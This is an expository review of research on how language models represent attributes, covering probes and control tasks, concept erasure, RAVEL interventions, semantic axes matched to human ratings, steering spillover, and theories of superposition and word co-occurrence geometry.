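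Researchers have more freedom to combine attributes when they can write the items themselves. Choo and colleagues gave each request three yes/no labels: whether it needs outside information, whether it needs a calculation or other processing, and whether it changes anything in the world. For each of 210 scenarios, a language model wrote eight requests, one for every combination of labels. These requests made up half of the training set, and the other half was also balanced. In four models, probes got all three labels right for 92.5% to 94.8% of new requests.

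They also wrote 220 requests with misleading wording, such as one that mentions "Current Stock" but already contains the requested number. On these, the probes beat the best text-only classifier by about 20 to 24 percentage points. The equivalent test for a feather probe would use only penguins and bats. A probe that detects only flight would classify 160 of the 200 animals in the table correctly, but it would get all the flightless birds and all the flying mammals and insects wrong.

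### What control tasks can rule out

Another worry is that the probe itself learns the task, using hidden states only to tell words apart. To test for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained a second probe to predict it. Only a probe that memorises words can do this. They used ELMo, a language model from 2018, and the task of identifying parts of speech:

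| | Accuracy on parts of speech | Accuracy on random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Probe with one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The more complex probe was barely more accurate but much better at memorising, which is one reason researchers usually prefer linear probes. Measuring selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on its second (97.2 against 96.6), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4).

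*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that accuracy on random labels comes only from the probe. Its prompting method reached 74% accuracy on random labels, although it was the least able to learn a task by itself according to another test.

Random labels can't show whether a probe mixes up correlated attributes, because shuffling the labels removes their correlation with every attribute. In the example with 200 animals, a probe that reads only flight is 80% accurate for feathers. On shuffled labels it would be right about half the time, so it would have a selectivity of 30 points without reading feathers.

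A stricter control shuffles the feather labels separately among the animals that fly and those that don't. Flight then predicts the shuffled labels as well as the real ones, so the flight probe's selectivity falls to zero. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses this kind of control on probes that predict whether a hidden state from one point in a model's written reasoning will help the model answer directly. States from early points help more often, so the study shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers still beat their controls, which means they detect something besides position. The average margin was 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The same control would suit word properties such as age of learning, whose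 labels could be shuffled only among words of similar frequency.

### Erasing an attribute

Researchers also use probes to test whether a model relies on an attribute. They remove the attribute from the hidden states and check whether the model gets worse at a task. One early method trains a probe, removes its direction from every hidden state, and repeats these steps until no probe can predict the attribute. But if the probe's direction mixes the attribute with a correlated one, each step also removes part of the correlated attribute.

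Kumar and colleagues tested the erasure method on classifiers they had trained not to use the erased attribute, so erasing it should not have affected them. For a task of judging whether one sentence contradicts another, they erased information about whether negation words such as "nobody" were present. Whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data used for erasure, the classifier's accuracy eventually fell to chance. A drop in performance after erasure is therefore weak evidence that a model used the erased attribute.

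A better erasure method doesn't escape the problem. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that no linear probe can do better than a constant guess if and only if the average hidden state is the same with and without the attribute. Their method makes these averages equal while changing the hidden states as little as possible. In the feather example, the averages differ by w_A + 0.6·w_B, so equalising them has to alter flight too. Without noise, and with half of the animals feathered, every animal ends up with the same feather value. Their flight values become:

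| | Flight value before | Flight value after |
|---|---|---|
| Robin | 1 | 0.7 |
| Penguin | 0 | −0.3 |
| Bat | 1 | 1.3 |
| Dog | 0 | 0.3 |

With the proportions above, the average is now 0.6 both for animals with feathers and for those without. But a probe trained only on flying animals can still distinguish the robin from the bat, because their values differ by 0.6. The gap between the robin and the dog has shrunk from 1 to 0.4, so the model may be worse at detecting that robins fly.

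He, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that if two yes/no labels are correlated, any method that hides the first from linear probes, both overall and within each group defined by the second, also removes all linear information about the second. After using LEACE on four image models and 85 pairs of facial attributes, they could still detect the erased attribute within groups defined by the other attribute.

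The paper's own version of erasure removes the difference within each group, which in the example is w_A, and leaves flight untouched. A probe could then still guess feathers from flight with 80% accuracy, because the two often occur together in animals. Erasure within groups is the more suitable test of whether a model uses feathers separately from flight. The experiments used images, so how well the method works in language models remains to be tested.

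### Changing one attribute of a city

To test whether attributes can be separated, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, replace part of a model's hidden state and check how its answers change. For example, as the model completes "Paris is in the continent of", they replace part of its hidden state for "Paris" with the same part from a sentence about Tokyo. If that part holds the continent, the model should now answer "Asia". If it holds only the continent, the same replacement should leave "French" as the answer to "People in Paris speak".

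For each attribute, one score records how often the targeted answer changes as intended, and another how often the other answers stay the same. The final score is the average of the two. The benchmark covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, occupations and 563 physical objects, whose attributes include colour, size and biological category. The next table gives results for Llama 2 7B, in per cent:

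| Part of the hidden state replaced | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Latents of a sparse autoencoder | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Directions from a linear probe | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Directions trained to change the target attribute | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Directions trained to change it and preserve the others | 60.1 | 65.6 |

An intervention that did nothing would score about 50, since it would preserve every other answer and never change the target. The probe and the sparse autoencoder score little or no better. The last two methods, both forms of distributed alignment search, do better because they learn their directions from interventions. Training the directions to leave other attributes unchanged serves much the same purpose as balancing the items for a probe.

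Even the best method could separate a city's language from its continent, but not its country from its language or its latitude from its longitude. All five methods that used labels had trouble with the same pairs, so the difficulty probably comes from the model. The model might store country and language along overlapping directions, or it might store them separately and work out the language from the country in later layers, so that changing the country also changes the language.

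If the model computes one attribute from another, the two should be easier to separate in layers after that step. For the country attribute, the share of other answers that stayed the same rose from about 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16. This fits the second explanation, but it also fits a model that gradually moves overlapping directions apart.

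## Do attributes that people associate lie along similar directions?

In RAVEL, no method could change a city's country without also changing its language, perhaps because the model stores the two attributes along overlapping directions. This overlap might follow the associations that people make. If so, the directions for softness and kindness, for example, should form an acute angle, because people tend to think of soft things as kind. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* tested this prediction in static embeddings, and *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (Kozlowski and Boutyline, 2026) tested it in hidden states. In both cases, the angles closely followed people's associations. Part of the reason may be that people approve of many of the attributes, such as kindness and beauty.

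### The semantic differential

The prediction goes back to the *semantic differential*, which the psychologists Osgood, Suci and Tannenbaum set out in 1957. People rate words on scales between two opposites, such as soft–hard or ugly–beautiful. Their ratings on different scales are strongly correlated, so three dimensions account for much of the variation: evaluation (good or bad), potency (strong or weak) and activity (active or passive). Researchers found similar dimensions in many countries. *Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space* (2026) relates them to the dimensions psychologists use to describe emotions: how pleasant, powerful and excited a feeling is.

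If a model's directions have the same structure, the directions for dozens of attributes should lie mostly within a space of a few dimensions, even though the model has thousands.

### Building an axis from opposites

To find a direction for an attribute, researchers usually subtract the vectors of words at one pole from those at the other. Grand, Blank and colleagues (2018), in *Semantic Projection*, did this with GloVe vectors. Their axis for size was

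size = average of (large, big, huge) − average of (small, little, tiny)

An animal's position on this axis is its *semantic projection*, calculated as the dot product of the animal's vector with the axis, divided by the axis's length. The same axis can rank animals, cities or mythological creatures.

Grand, Blank and colleagues tested 52 combinations of a category and an attribute, such as animals by danger and clothing by wealth, and had 25 people rate the items for each. The median correlation between the projections and the ratings was 0.47, but individual correlations ranged from 0.94 for first names by gender to −0.15 for cities by cost. Disagreement among people doesn't explain most of the failures, because in the journal version, *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features* (2022), the averages from two halves of the raters typically correlated at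 0.94.

Both poles are necessary. When Grand and colleagues used only one, such as the average of "large", "big" and "huge", the median correlation fell to 0.06. The vector for "big" reflects many properties unrelated to size, such as being a common adjective, and "small" shares most of them. Subtracting one vector from the other cancels what they share, but the remaining difference is fairly small because antonyms occur in similar contexts and so have similar vectors. Lucy, Tadimeti and Bamman had to deal with this problem when they extended the method to BERT's hidden states in *Discovering Differences in the Representation of People using Contextualized Semantic Axes* (2022).

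An axis built from one pair of antonyms is noisy. In the 2018 version of their paper, Grand and colleagues compared each single difference, such as "huge" minus "tiny", with the average of the other eight for the same attribute. The mean cosine was 0.53. It was only 0.095 when they used the averages for other attributes, so the differences for an attribute did share something specific to that attribute.

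The words used to build an axis also matter. Erk and Apidianaki (2024), in *Adjusting Interpretable Dimensions in Embedding Space with Human Judgments*, measured how often an axis puts two items in the same order as people do. Guessing would give about 50%. Axes built from antonyms in GloVe reached 87% for names by gender but only 48% for animals by intelligence, with an average of 64%. Fitting an axis to human ratings alone gave just 54%, probably because vectors with this many dimensions can fit even scrambled ratings perfectly. Using antonyms and ratings together raised the average to 80%. Badly chosen antonyms can therefore give a poor result even when the vectors encode the attribute.

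### Angles between axes in static embeddings

*Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* studied the angles between axes. It used an American survey of 1,750 people, in which about 24 people rated each word on each scale. For the static embeddings of Google's Gemma 3 models, the researchers kept 28 of the scales and the 301 words that are single tokens, and built each axis from ten antonym pairs.

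Correlations between words' positions on the axes and people's ratings ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. For every pair of axes, the researchers then compared the cosine between them with the correlation between the same two scales in the survey. In Gemma 3 12B, many cosines were below 0.05 and many others were between 0.1 and 0.3. Over all 378 pairs, the correlation between the cosines and the survey correlations was 0.76. The axes therefore overlap mainly where people associate the attributes. If the vectors merely shared a few dominant dimensions, all the axes might overlap.

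In *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, whitening the vectors, as Park and colleagues did, lowered the average correlation between words' positions and people's ratings by about 20%. The paper takes this as a sign that people's judgements draw on the overlap between directions.

### The same test in hidden states

Static embeddings don't show whether this structure is still present in the middle layers, where researchers usually steer models. Kozlowski and Boutyline therefore repeated the test with hidden states, using 32 scales and all 360 words in the survey. They took the hidden states from layer 8 of Llama 3.2 3B, about 30% of the way through the network, and layer 40 of Llama 3.1 70B, halfway through.

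For each word, they gave the model four prompts, such as a request to define the word or to describe what comes to mind. They averaged the hidden states over all the tokens in each prompt, and then over the four prompts. They did the same for ten pairs of antonyms per scale, and calculated each axis as

axis = (1/10) Σ (h(positive word) − h(negative word))

where h is the averaged hidden state and the sum runs over the ten pairs. The tokens that come before the word in a prompt have the same hidden states for every word, so they cancel out in the subtraction.

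| | Static embeddings, Gemma 3 | Hidden states, Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Words and scales | 301 and 28 | 360 and 32 |
| Correlation of words' positions with ratings | 0.3 to 0.7 | above 0.3 at worst, above 0.8 at best |
| Variance in words' positions due to three components | 40% to 55% | over 70% |

The correlations with ratings were slightly higher in the 3B model than in the 70B model. The cosines between axes again followed the correlations between scales closely, and Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 32 billion parameters gave similar results. A few survey words, such as "slow" and "calm", are also poles of a scale. This guarantees some agreement, but the effect should be small because the survey has hundreds of words.

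Kozlowski and Boutyline also applied principal components analysis to the axes themselves. This method finds the direction that accounts for the most variance among them, then the best direction at right angles to it, and so on. If the 32 axes were orthogonal and equally long, each component would account for 1/32 of the variance, or 3.1%, and three would account for 9.4%. The first three components actually accounted for over 45% in the 3B model and over 33% in the 70B model.

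Fairly small overlaps between axes can produce figures like these. If every pair of axes had the same cosine c, the first component would account for (1 + 31c)/32 of the variance, which is 13% for a cosine of 0.1 and 32% for a cosine of 0.3. So the axes can share much of their variance even when most of the angles between them are well above 60 degrees.

The first component was close to good–bad in both the survey and the models. The second and third didn't match one to one, but the three-dimensional spaces matched well after the researchers rotated both to find the best fit. This test is lenient because they could choose any rotation. In Gemma's static embeddings, the second component also differed from potency. It ran from words like "plain" to words like "spicy", which *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* describes as vibrancy.

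### Steering one attribute and measuring another

Overlapping axes should also affect what a model does when researchers steer it. Suppose that beautiful–ugly and soft–hard have a cosine of 0.4, and let b and s be the two axes, each scaled to length 1. Adding one unit of b to a word's hidden state w changes its position on the softness axis to

(w + b) · s = w · s + b · s = w · s + 0.4

The geometry alone means that the word moves one unit towards "beautiful" and 0.4 units towards "soft". The model's answers might still not change, because its later layers may not use this axis to determine softness.

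To find out, Kozlowski and Boutyline asked the models, for example, whether they associated "piano" more with "soft" or "hard". They started the answer for the model with "I find piano to be more" and compared the scores it gave to the two adjectives as the next word:

P(soft) = exp(z(soft)) / (exp(z(soft)) + exp(z(hard)))

where z is the model's score for a token. They then repeated the question while steering the word "piano" along a different axis, such as beautiful–ugly:

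w′ = w + 0.33 |w| b

If the hidden state has length 10, adding the beauty direction at a strength of 0.33 moves it 3.3 units in that direction. With a cosine of 0.4 between the beauty and "soft" directions, this also moves the word 1.32 units towards "soft". The strength of 0.33 was chosen because in trials it changed the answers without making them incoherent.

They applied the change only to the tokens of the word itself, in both the question and the started answer. They left the final token, "more", unchanged. The model predicts the next word from that token, so steering couldn't directly push it towards saying "soft" and had to work by changing how the model represented the piano.

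The *spillover* is the change in P(soft). For instance, if steering towards "beautiful" raises P(soft) from 0.60 to 0.68, the spillover is 0.08. The researchers also steered each word the opposite way, towards "ugly", and reversed the sign of those results before averaging over words. They repeated this for every combination of a steered axis and a different scale.

The cosine between two axes strongly predicted both the direction and the size of the spillover. In *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, which steered static embeddings in a similar way, spillover averaged about 10 percentage points for the most closely aligned pairs in Gemma 3 1B. In *PERSONA* (2026), steering a model to be more nervous also made it more careless, and the effect on carelessness was 18% as large as the effect on nervousness.

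### Weaker effects in the larger model

Spillover was much smaller in Llama 3.1 70B than in the 3B model. Steering towards "beautiful" also had only about a tenth as much effect on whether the 70B called a word beautiful. Kozlowski and Boutyline therefore attribute the small spillover to general resistance to steering, rather than to larger models keeping attributes more separate.

A fairer comparison would divide the spillover by the effect on the steered scale. Suppose steering raises P(beautiful) by 0.20 and P(soft) by 0.08 in one model, and by 0.02 and 0.008 in another. The spillover is ten times smaller in the second model, but it is 40% of the main effect in both models. The 70B model's ratio could still be somewhat lower, since its axes share less of their variance.

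Differences in probability can also hide an effect when a model is very sure of its answers. An increase of 1 in the log odds raises a probability of 0.5 to 0.73, but it raises 0.99 only to 0.996. Kozlowski and Boutyline found this problem in Qwen3 1.7B, where many spillovers seemed to be about zero until they measured them in log odds. A similar problem may have contributed to the small effects in the 70B model.

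### Does approval explain the overlap?

Most of the scales have a pole that people like and one that they dislike, such as kind–cruel or wise–foolish. Averaging ten antonym pairs reduces what is peculiar to each pair, but it keeps everything they have in common, including approval. Suppose that two axes are

kind = 0.6 × good + 0.8 × u

beautiful = 0.6 × good + 0.8 × v

where "good" is a direction for general approval, and u and v are what is specific to kindness and beauty. All three have length 1 and are at right angles. The two axes then have a cosine of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, although what is specific to them doesn't overlap at all.

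Approval could also explain part of the 0.76 correlation between cosines and survey correlations. Some scales start at the pleasant end (kind–cruel) and others at the unpleasant end (foolish–wise), so many pairs of scales should have negative cosines. If a model's axes had only approval in common, many of the cosines would still have the right sign.

That would still be a similarity to people, whose ratings also depend heavily on evaluation, but a much simpler one than a separate angle for every pair of attributes. One way to test this is to choose antonyms that people like equally. For example, an axis for caution could combine cautious–bold, which are both flattering, with timid–rash, which are both unflattering.

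Subtracting a single good–bad direction from all the axes, though easier, might leave much of the approval in them. In *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* (2026), a probe on Qwen3-4B distinguished positive from negative sentences with a score of 0.909, where guessing gives 0.5. After the researchers removed a direction for pleasantness and retrained the probe, it still scored 0.907, so other directions evidently contain nearly all the same information.

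### Mixed axes and inferences

The overlap may also come partly from how researchers estimate the axes. As in the example of feathers and flight, subtracting averages produces overlapping directions for correlated attributes even when the model stores them at right angles. Words for kindness, such as "gentle" and "tender", also suggest softness, so a kindness axis built from them will partly measure softness.

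*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) shows how large this effect can be. When about 90% of the examples came from one group of topics, a direction built from averages had a cosine of 0.85 with the direction for that topic. Its steering score fell from 0.565 to 0.306. Removing the topic direction gave a score of 0.583. Ten antonym pairs are probably less one-sided than those examples, but nobody balanced them for softness.

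Spillover can't establish whether the model's own directions overlap. If an estimated kindness axis contains some softness, adding it to a word adds softness too. The model's output would then describe the word as softer even if the model stored kindness and softness at right angles. Axes containing more softness would also have both higher cosines with the softness axis and more spillover.

A model might also infer one attribute from another. If its later layers conclude that a beautiful piano is probably soft, steering towards beauty will affect softness whatever the angle between the directions. Spillover would then follow people's associations, and so would correlate with the cosines, which follow them as well. Researchers could check for this by removing the softness from the beauty axis:

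b − (b · s) s = b − 0.4 s

Steering with this vector leaves the word's position on the softness axis unchanged. If the spillover disappears, it must have come from the overlap between the two estimated axes. If it remains, the model is either inferring softness or reading it from directions that the axis misses.

*Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) tried something similar with personality traits. Making the trait directions orthogonal reduced their dependence on one another but made steering much less effective. The part they shared therefore mattered for the model's behaviour, though it could have been approval or some other general quality of the text. However, *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) found that its directions for the same kind of traits were nearly orthogonal, which suggests that the angles between directions depend strongly on how researchers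 build them.

### Attributes within one category

The survey's words include "army", "city", "thief", "puppies" and "tornado", so its correlations mostly reflect differences between very different kinds of things. Within a category, the same attributes can be related differently. Here is an example with invented ratings from 1 to 5:

| | Pleasant | Soft |
|---|---|---|
| Rose | 5 | 4 |
| Lily | 4 | 5 |
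| Sword | 2 | 1 |
| Whip | 1 | 2 |

Across all four words, pleasantness and softness correlate at 0.8, because the flowers score higher than the weapons on both. But within each category, the more pleasant word is the less soft one, so the correlation there is −1.

The cosine between two axes is a single number for the whole vocabulary, so it can't match correlations that differ between categories. For instance, larger houses usually cost more, while smaller hearing aids may cost more than bulky ones. A model could still represent both patterns correctly by placing individual houses and hearing aids at the right points on the size and cost axes.

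Kozlowski and Boutyline's results therefore support the claim that attributes people associate with each other across the vocabulary have overlapping estimated directions. The results don't show that a model represents which attributes go together among birds. The scales in the study also cover mainly general qualities, such as softness and beauty. Many attributes people list for birds, such as feathers, have no opposite, so researchers would have to build axes for them in another way, for instance from animals with and without feathers.

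The ratings from Grand and colleagues would allow a first test within categories, since people rated the same animals for size, danger and intelligence. Researchers could calculate how size and danger correlate in the animal ratings, and check whether the animals' positions on a model's size and danger axes correlate in the same way. They could then steer the word "mouse" towards "large" and see whether the correlation among animals or the correlation across all words better predicts the change in the model's judgement of its danger.

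## Why would training on text produce typicality and correlated directions?

Estimated directions for associated attributes overlap in Llama and Qwen models, although training only adjusted the models to predict the next token. To explain the overlap, and any typicality in the vectors, researchers have to work out which vectors a network will form when it fits the patterns in its training data. They have done this in full only for networks much simpler than a language model, the simplest of which learns from a table of attributes instead of text.

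### Splitting a table into modes

In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) analysed a network that receives an item, such as a canary, and learns to output its attributes. One matrix of weights turns the input into a hidden state, and a second turns the hidden state into predicted attributes. The network is *linear*, meaning it only multiplies values by weights and adds the results.

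What it learns depends on the *singular value decomposition* (SVD) of the table of items and attributes. The SVD splits the table into a sum of simpler tables called *modes*:

table = s₁ v₁ u₁ᵀ + s₂ v₂ u₂ᵀ + …

The vector v₁ holds a weight for each item, and u₁ holds a weight for each attribute. Multiplying each item's weight by each attribute's weight gives a table, and the *singular value* s₁ scales this table. A mode therefore pairs a set of correlated attributes with the items that have them. The first mode reproduces as much of the original table as one pair of vectors can, and each later mode does the same for what remains.

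The table of four birds has three modes. Here they are, calculated without subtracting the column averages and scaled so that the robin's weight is always 1:

| | Share of squared entries | Robin | Sparrow | Hawk | Penguin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First mode | 82% | 1 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| Second mode | 13% | 1 | 1 | −0.87 | −2.62 |
| Third mode | 4% | 1 | 1 | −4.63 | 2.29 |

In the first mode, feathers and laying eggs have the highest attribute weights (1 each, scaled the same way), followed by flying (0.84), singing and being small (0.62 each), and swimming (0.16). The second mode contrasts the penguin, and to a lesser degree the hawk, with the two songbirds.

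Saxe and colleagues define an item's typicality as its weight in a mode, and the category's prototype as the mode's attribute weights. Apart from a constant for the number of items, each determines the other:

v_i = (1/s) Σ u_m o_im, summed over attributes

u_m = (1/s) Σ v_i o_im, summed over items

where o_im is 1 if item i has attribute m and 0 if not. An item is typical if it has the attributes that matter in the prototype, and an attribute matters if typical items have it. That sounds circular, but the decomposition settles both at once, and nobody has to say in advance which items belong together.

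Rosch and Mervis's family resemblance score counts every member equally when weighting the attributes, so it is a first approximation to the weights of the first mode. The four birds scored 15, 15, 11 and 9. If we weight each bird by its score, recalculate the attribute weights and add them up again, the new scores are 201, 201, 141 and 109, in the proportions 1, 1, 0.70 and 0.54. With more rounds, these proportions converge to those of the first mode's weights, so the two methods order the birds the same way.

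The 82% is less impressive than it looks because the table was not centred. The first mode of an uncentred table of zeros and ones mostly reflects the average row, and half of this table's sixteen ones are in the columns for feathers and eggs, which all four birds share.

The definition also makes typicality depend on how far a member lies along an axis, rather than how close it is to the category's average. If a mode separates birds from fish, the most typical birds are those furthest from the fish. Along the first mode, the four birds lie at 2.18, 2.18, 1.52 and 1.16. The two at 2.18 are the most typical by this definition, but the hawk, at 1.52, is closest to the birds' average of 1.76. A study that measures distance from the centroid could therefore rank the same vectors differently from one that measures position along a direction.

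### Broad distinctions first

The modes also determine the order of learning. If the network starts with small random weights, the strength a of each mode follows an S-shaped curve from a small starting value a₀ up to its singular value s:

a(t) = s e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀)

Here t counts passes through the data, and τ is larger when the network learns in smaller steps. The network takes roughly (τ/s) ln(s/a₀) to learn a mode, so it learns strong modes first. For the four birds, the first two modes have singular values of 3.63 and 1.46. If we ignore the logarithm, the second mode takes about two and a half times as long as the first. A network with a single matrix learns the same modes but takes about the same time to learn each one, so the order comes from having two layers.

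An item's position in the hidden layer along a mode is

h_i = √a(t) v_i

apart from a rotation of the whole space. Items start close together and separate as the network learns each mode.

Along the way, the network makes mistakes that come from correlated attributes. Saxe and colleagues illustrate this with a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. Suppose that all four grow, the animals move, the plants have roots, and each item has one attribute of its own, which for the canary is flight. The network's prediction for "can fly" then goes through these stages:

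| Distinctions learned so far | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| What all four have in common | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Animals from plants | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Canary from salmon | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Halfway through training, the network partly predicts that salmon fly, although no training example pairs salmon with flying. It has learned that moving and flying go together, but not yet which animals are exceptions. A network with only two hidden units would lack the capacity to learn the last step, so it would never get past the third row.

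A category can emerge even if no attribute belongs to all its members. Saxe and colleagues consider K_o items that have each of K_f attributes with probability p, hidden among N_o items and N_f attributes that otherwise go together with a lower probability q. The network picks up the category only if its *coherence* is above 1:

C = ((p − q)² / (q(1 − q))) × K_o K_f / √(N_o N_f)

When p is 0.4 and q is 0.1, the first factor is 1. Among 1,000 items and 1,600 attributes, a category of 40 items and 40 attributes then has a coherence of 1.26, so the network detects it even though each member lacks most of the category's attributes. With 30 items, the coherence falls to 0.95 and the network doesn't detect the category.

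New attributes also generalise more strongly from typical items. If the network learns that item i has a new attribute by changing only the weights from the hidden layer to that attribute, the attribute generalises to item j with strength (h_i · h_j) / |h_i|². Among the four birds, an attribute learned for the robin generalises to the sparrow with strength 1, to the hawk with 0.43 and to the penguin with 0.24. An attribute learned for the penguin generalises to the hawk with strength 0.33 and to the songbirds with 0.23. Misra and colleagues found a weaker version of this pattern when they tested language models with sentences like "Robins can dax".

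Saxe and colleagues proved these results for linear networks with uncorrelated inputs and small initial weights. They compare the network with psychological findings only qualitatively. A language model is nonlinear, its inputs are words whose meaning depends on context, and it has to learn from sentences that robins fly, without a table of attributes. Many of the sentences that mention a robin don't describe it.

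### Overlap that hurts and overlap that helps

GPT-2 small has 768 numbers in each hidden state but has to represent far more than 768 properties. It can do so by *superposition*, which means storing more properties than it has dimensions, along directions that can't all be at right angles. The usual account of superposition comes from toy models that Elhage and colleagues published in 2022. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues describe these models in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) and argue that the account is incomplete.

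The toy models are autoencoders, networks that compress a list of attribute values into a shorter vector and then rebuild the list. If f_i is the value of attribute i and w_i its direction, the rebuilt value is

f̂_i = ReLU(|w_i|² f_i + Σ (w_i · w_j) f_j + b_i)

where the sum covers all attributes other than i. The first term is the signal. The sum is the *interference* that other attributes cause because their directions overlap with w_i. The constant b_i shifts the result up or down, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

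When attributes are rare and unrelated, interference between them is noise. Suppose an autoencoder stores two attributes in one dimension, as +1 and −1. If only the first is present, the network computes 1 for the first and −1 for the second, and ReLU corrects the −1 to 0. If both are present, they cancel and the network loses both. Opposite directions therefore let two attributes share a dimension with little error if they almost never occur together, such as being a bird and being a tax return.

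If the two attributes always occur together, the network can give both the same direction, with a length of 1/√2. Each attribute then gets half of its value from its own signal and half from its partner's, so the overlap helps the network recover the correct value of 1 for both. But an item with only one of the attributes gets a value of 0.5 for each, much as the salmon gets a partial value for flying.

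Prieto and colleagues generalise this. The best linear autoencoder with m dimensions keeps the m strongest patterns of variation in the data. If the data contain no more than m such patterns (technically, if the covariance matrix of the attributes has a rank of at most m), then

interference on attribute i = (1 − |w_i|²) f_i

so the interference supplies exactly what the signal leaves out. The attributes of real things only come close to this condition. Some interference then remains harmful, and ReLU still has to suppress it.

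Two features of training favour the helpful kind. The first is *weight decay*, a penalty on large weights. A network that filters out interference needs a length of about 1 for each of its d directions, so its squared weights add up to about d. In a network that relies on shared patterns, they add up to only m. For 10,000 words (d) in 200 dimensions (m), the totals are about 10,000 and 200. The second feature is a tight bottleneck, where m is far smaller than d, which increases this difference and leaves less room to keep attributes apart.

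Correlated attributes do not always end up close together. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, trained small networks to choose the class with the most evidence. When they made the evidence for two classes appear together, the networks represented those classes at right angles. That makes sense for this task, because choosing between two classes that often appear together requires keeping them apart, whereas an autoencoder can use each to rebuild the other.

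Elhage and colleagues' autoencoders also kept correlated attributes at right angles. According to Prieto and colleagues, every pattern in those data was strong, so dropping any of them would have made paired attributes indistinguishable. Predicting the next word involves both treating similar words alike and telling them apart. "Robin" and "sparrow" suggest similar continuations, but sometimes only one of them is right. Stevinson and colleagues call it an open question whether networks mostly filter out interference or use it.

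### December and Christmas

To test the idea on realistic correlations, Prieto and colleagues took the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia text, excluding very common ones such as prepositions. Each example recorded which of these words appeared in a block of 20 lines or paragraphs. They trained autoencoders with ReLU to reconstruct these records.

With 200 dimensions, the words clustered into groups such as verbs, names and sports. The clusters faded at 800 dimensions and returned when the researchers added weight decay, as the theory predicts. The researchers judged this from two-dimensional maps of the vectors, which can make clusters look more distinct than they are.

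The months are a clearer example of this mechanism. January appears with February and December more often than with August, and in an autoencoder with 1,000 dimensions, the directions for the twelve months formed a circle in calendar order, with "Christmas" on December's side. In an idealised version, neighbouring months are 30 degrees apart and "Christmas" points the same way as "December". December then contributes 1 unit to rebuilding "Christmas", November and January 0.87 each, March and September nothing, and June −1. If a text mentions all twelve months, their contributions cancel, so the network doesn't wrongly reconstruct "Christmas". Prieto and colleagues found nearly this pattern in the trained network.

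For some words, the network's reconstruction depends almost entirely on the other words in the passage. "Beatles" and the surnames of the band members were too rare to get nearly independent directions. When one of them was the only word in the input, the network reconstructed it with an R² near zero. In real passages R² was above 0.5, and the other words improved the reconstruction of "Beatles" in 81% of the passages that contained it.

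Linear sharing alone seems to cover a small part of the vocabulary, though. In a model with 800 dimensions, a linear readout recovered the 522 most frequent words to the chosen standard (an R² of 0.5), while another 4,073 words needed the nonlinear step. Shared structure also disappears when there are enough dimensions. With 12 artificial attributes whose correlations ran in a circle, the autoencoder reproduced the circle when it had fewer than six dimensions and used opposite pairs from six to ten. At 12, it gave every attribute its own direction at right angles to the others. This may partly explain why Kozlowski and Boutyline's axes shared less of their variance in the 70B model than in the 3B one, but the two models differ in many other ways.

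Orderly geometry can also come from the task. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to answer questions such as whether Seattle is north-west of Denver. Each pair of cities appeared only once, so no two cities were correlated in the data. The network still arranged the cities as a map, because coordinates make the answer easy to compute. When the researchers kept only the directions that encode the coordinates inside the network, accuracy fell from 97.9% to 93.2%. When they removed only those directions, it fell to 22.4%. A circle or a map inside a model therefore does not prove that correlations in the text produced it.

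### Geometry from counts of word pairs

Text doesn't come with a table of attributes, but it does have a table of how often words appear near one another. Word2Vec learns from these counts alone. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, build on a proof that such models learn the strongest modes of the table

M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / (½(P_ij + P_i P_j))

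where P_i is how often word i occurs and P_ij how often words i and j occur close together. If the two words appear together three times as often as chance predicts, M is (3 − 1) / 2 = 1. If they appear together exactly as often as chance predicts, it is 0. A word's coordinate along each mode is the word's weight in that mode multiplied by the square root of the mode's strength. The formula has the same form as the one for the hidden layer in Saxe and colleagues' network, with neighbouring words in place of attributes.

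Karkada and colleagues then assume that how often two months occur together, relative to chance, depends only on how many months lie between them. They prove that, given this symmetry, the vectors must vary as sines and cosines of the time of year, and the two strongest modes form a circle. The same reasoning gives an open curve for years in history, because the sequence has a beginning and an end. For US states, which are spaced unevenly, they had to calculate the modes numerically. The predicted shapes matched those found in Word2Vec-style vectors trained on Wikipedia and in the hidden states of a large language model.

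The circle doesn't depend on sentences that mention two months. Karkada and colleagues deleted all the counts for pairs of months from a table of 25,000 words and still got the months in the right order around a circle. (They left out May, which has another meaning.) Other seasonal words carry the same information. For example, "ski" appears near "December" more often than near "August". The proof that the circle survives the deletion relies on the strength of the seasonal pattern growing with the number of seasonal words, while the months account for only 144 entries in the table. If the same holds for birds, a model could place "robin" near "bird" even if its training text never stated that a robin is a bird, as long as both words appear near "nest", "wings" and "song".

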